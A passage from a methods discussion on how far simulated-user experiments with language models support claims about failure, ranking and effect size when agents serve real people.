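Of the three kinds of claim, language-model stand-ins best support the claim that a method fails. An agent that can't help a customer who politely volunteers every detail will probably not help one who doesn't, if the simulator kept to its role. Williams and colleagues' experiments on manipulation support a claim of this kind. Success with a stand-in is much weaker evidence that a method works with people, because the stand-in, like the single GPT-4 prompt, may lack whatever would make the method fail.

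The evidence that rankings carry over from simulation to people is conditional. Dubois and colleagues' four methods kept their order, but they all started from the same small model and answered simple, single-turn instructions. A ranking is least reliable when the methods differ in how well they handle something the stand-in leaves out. For example, if simulated customers supply details unasked, an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains little from this skill and could lose to an agent that people would like less. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

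Effect sizes do not transfer without human data to calibrate them. Changing only the customer moved the agent's success rate by as much as 14 points, and Dubois and colleagues found that even the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback. With enough human data, a researcher could estimate a correction for a given stand-in and apply it to similar tasks, but HumanLM-opinion's uneven results suggest the correction may not hold far beyond those tasks.
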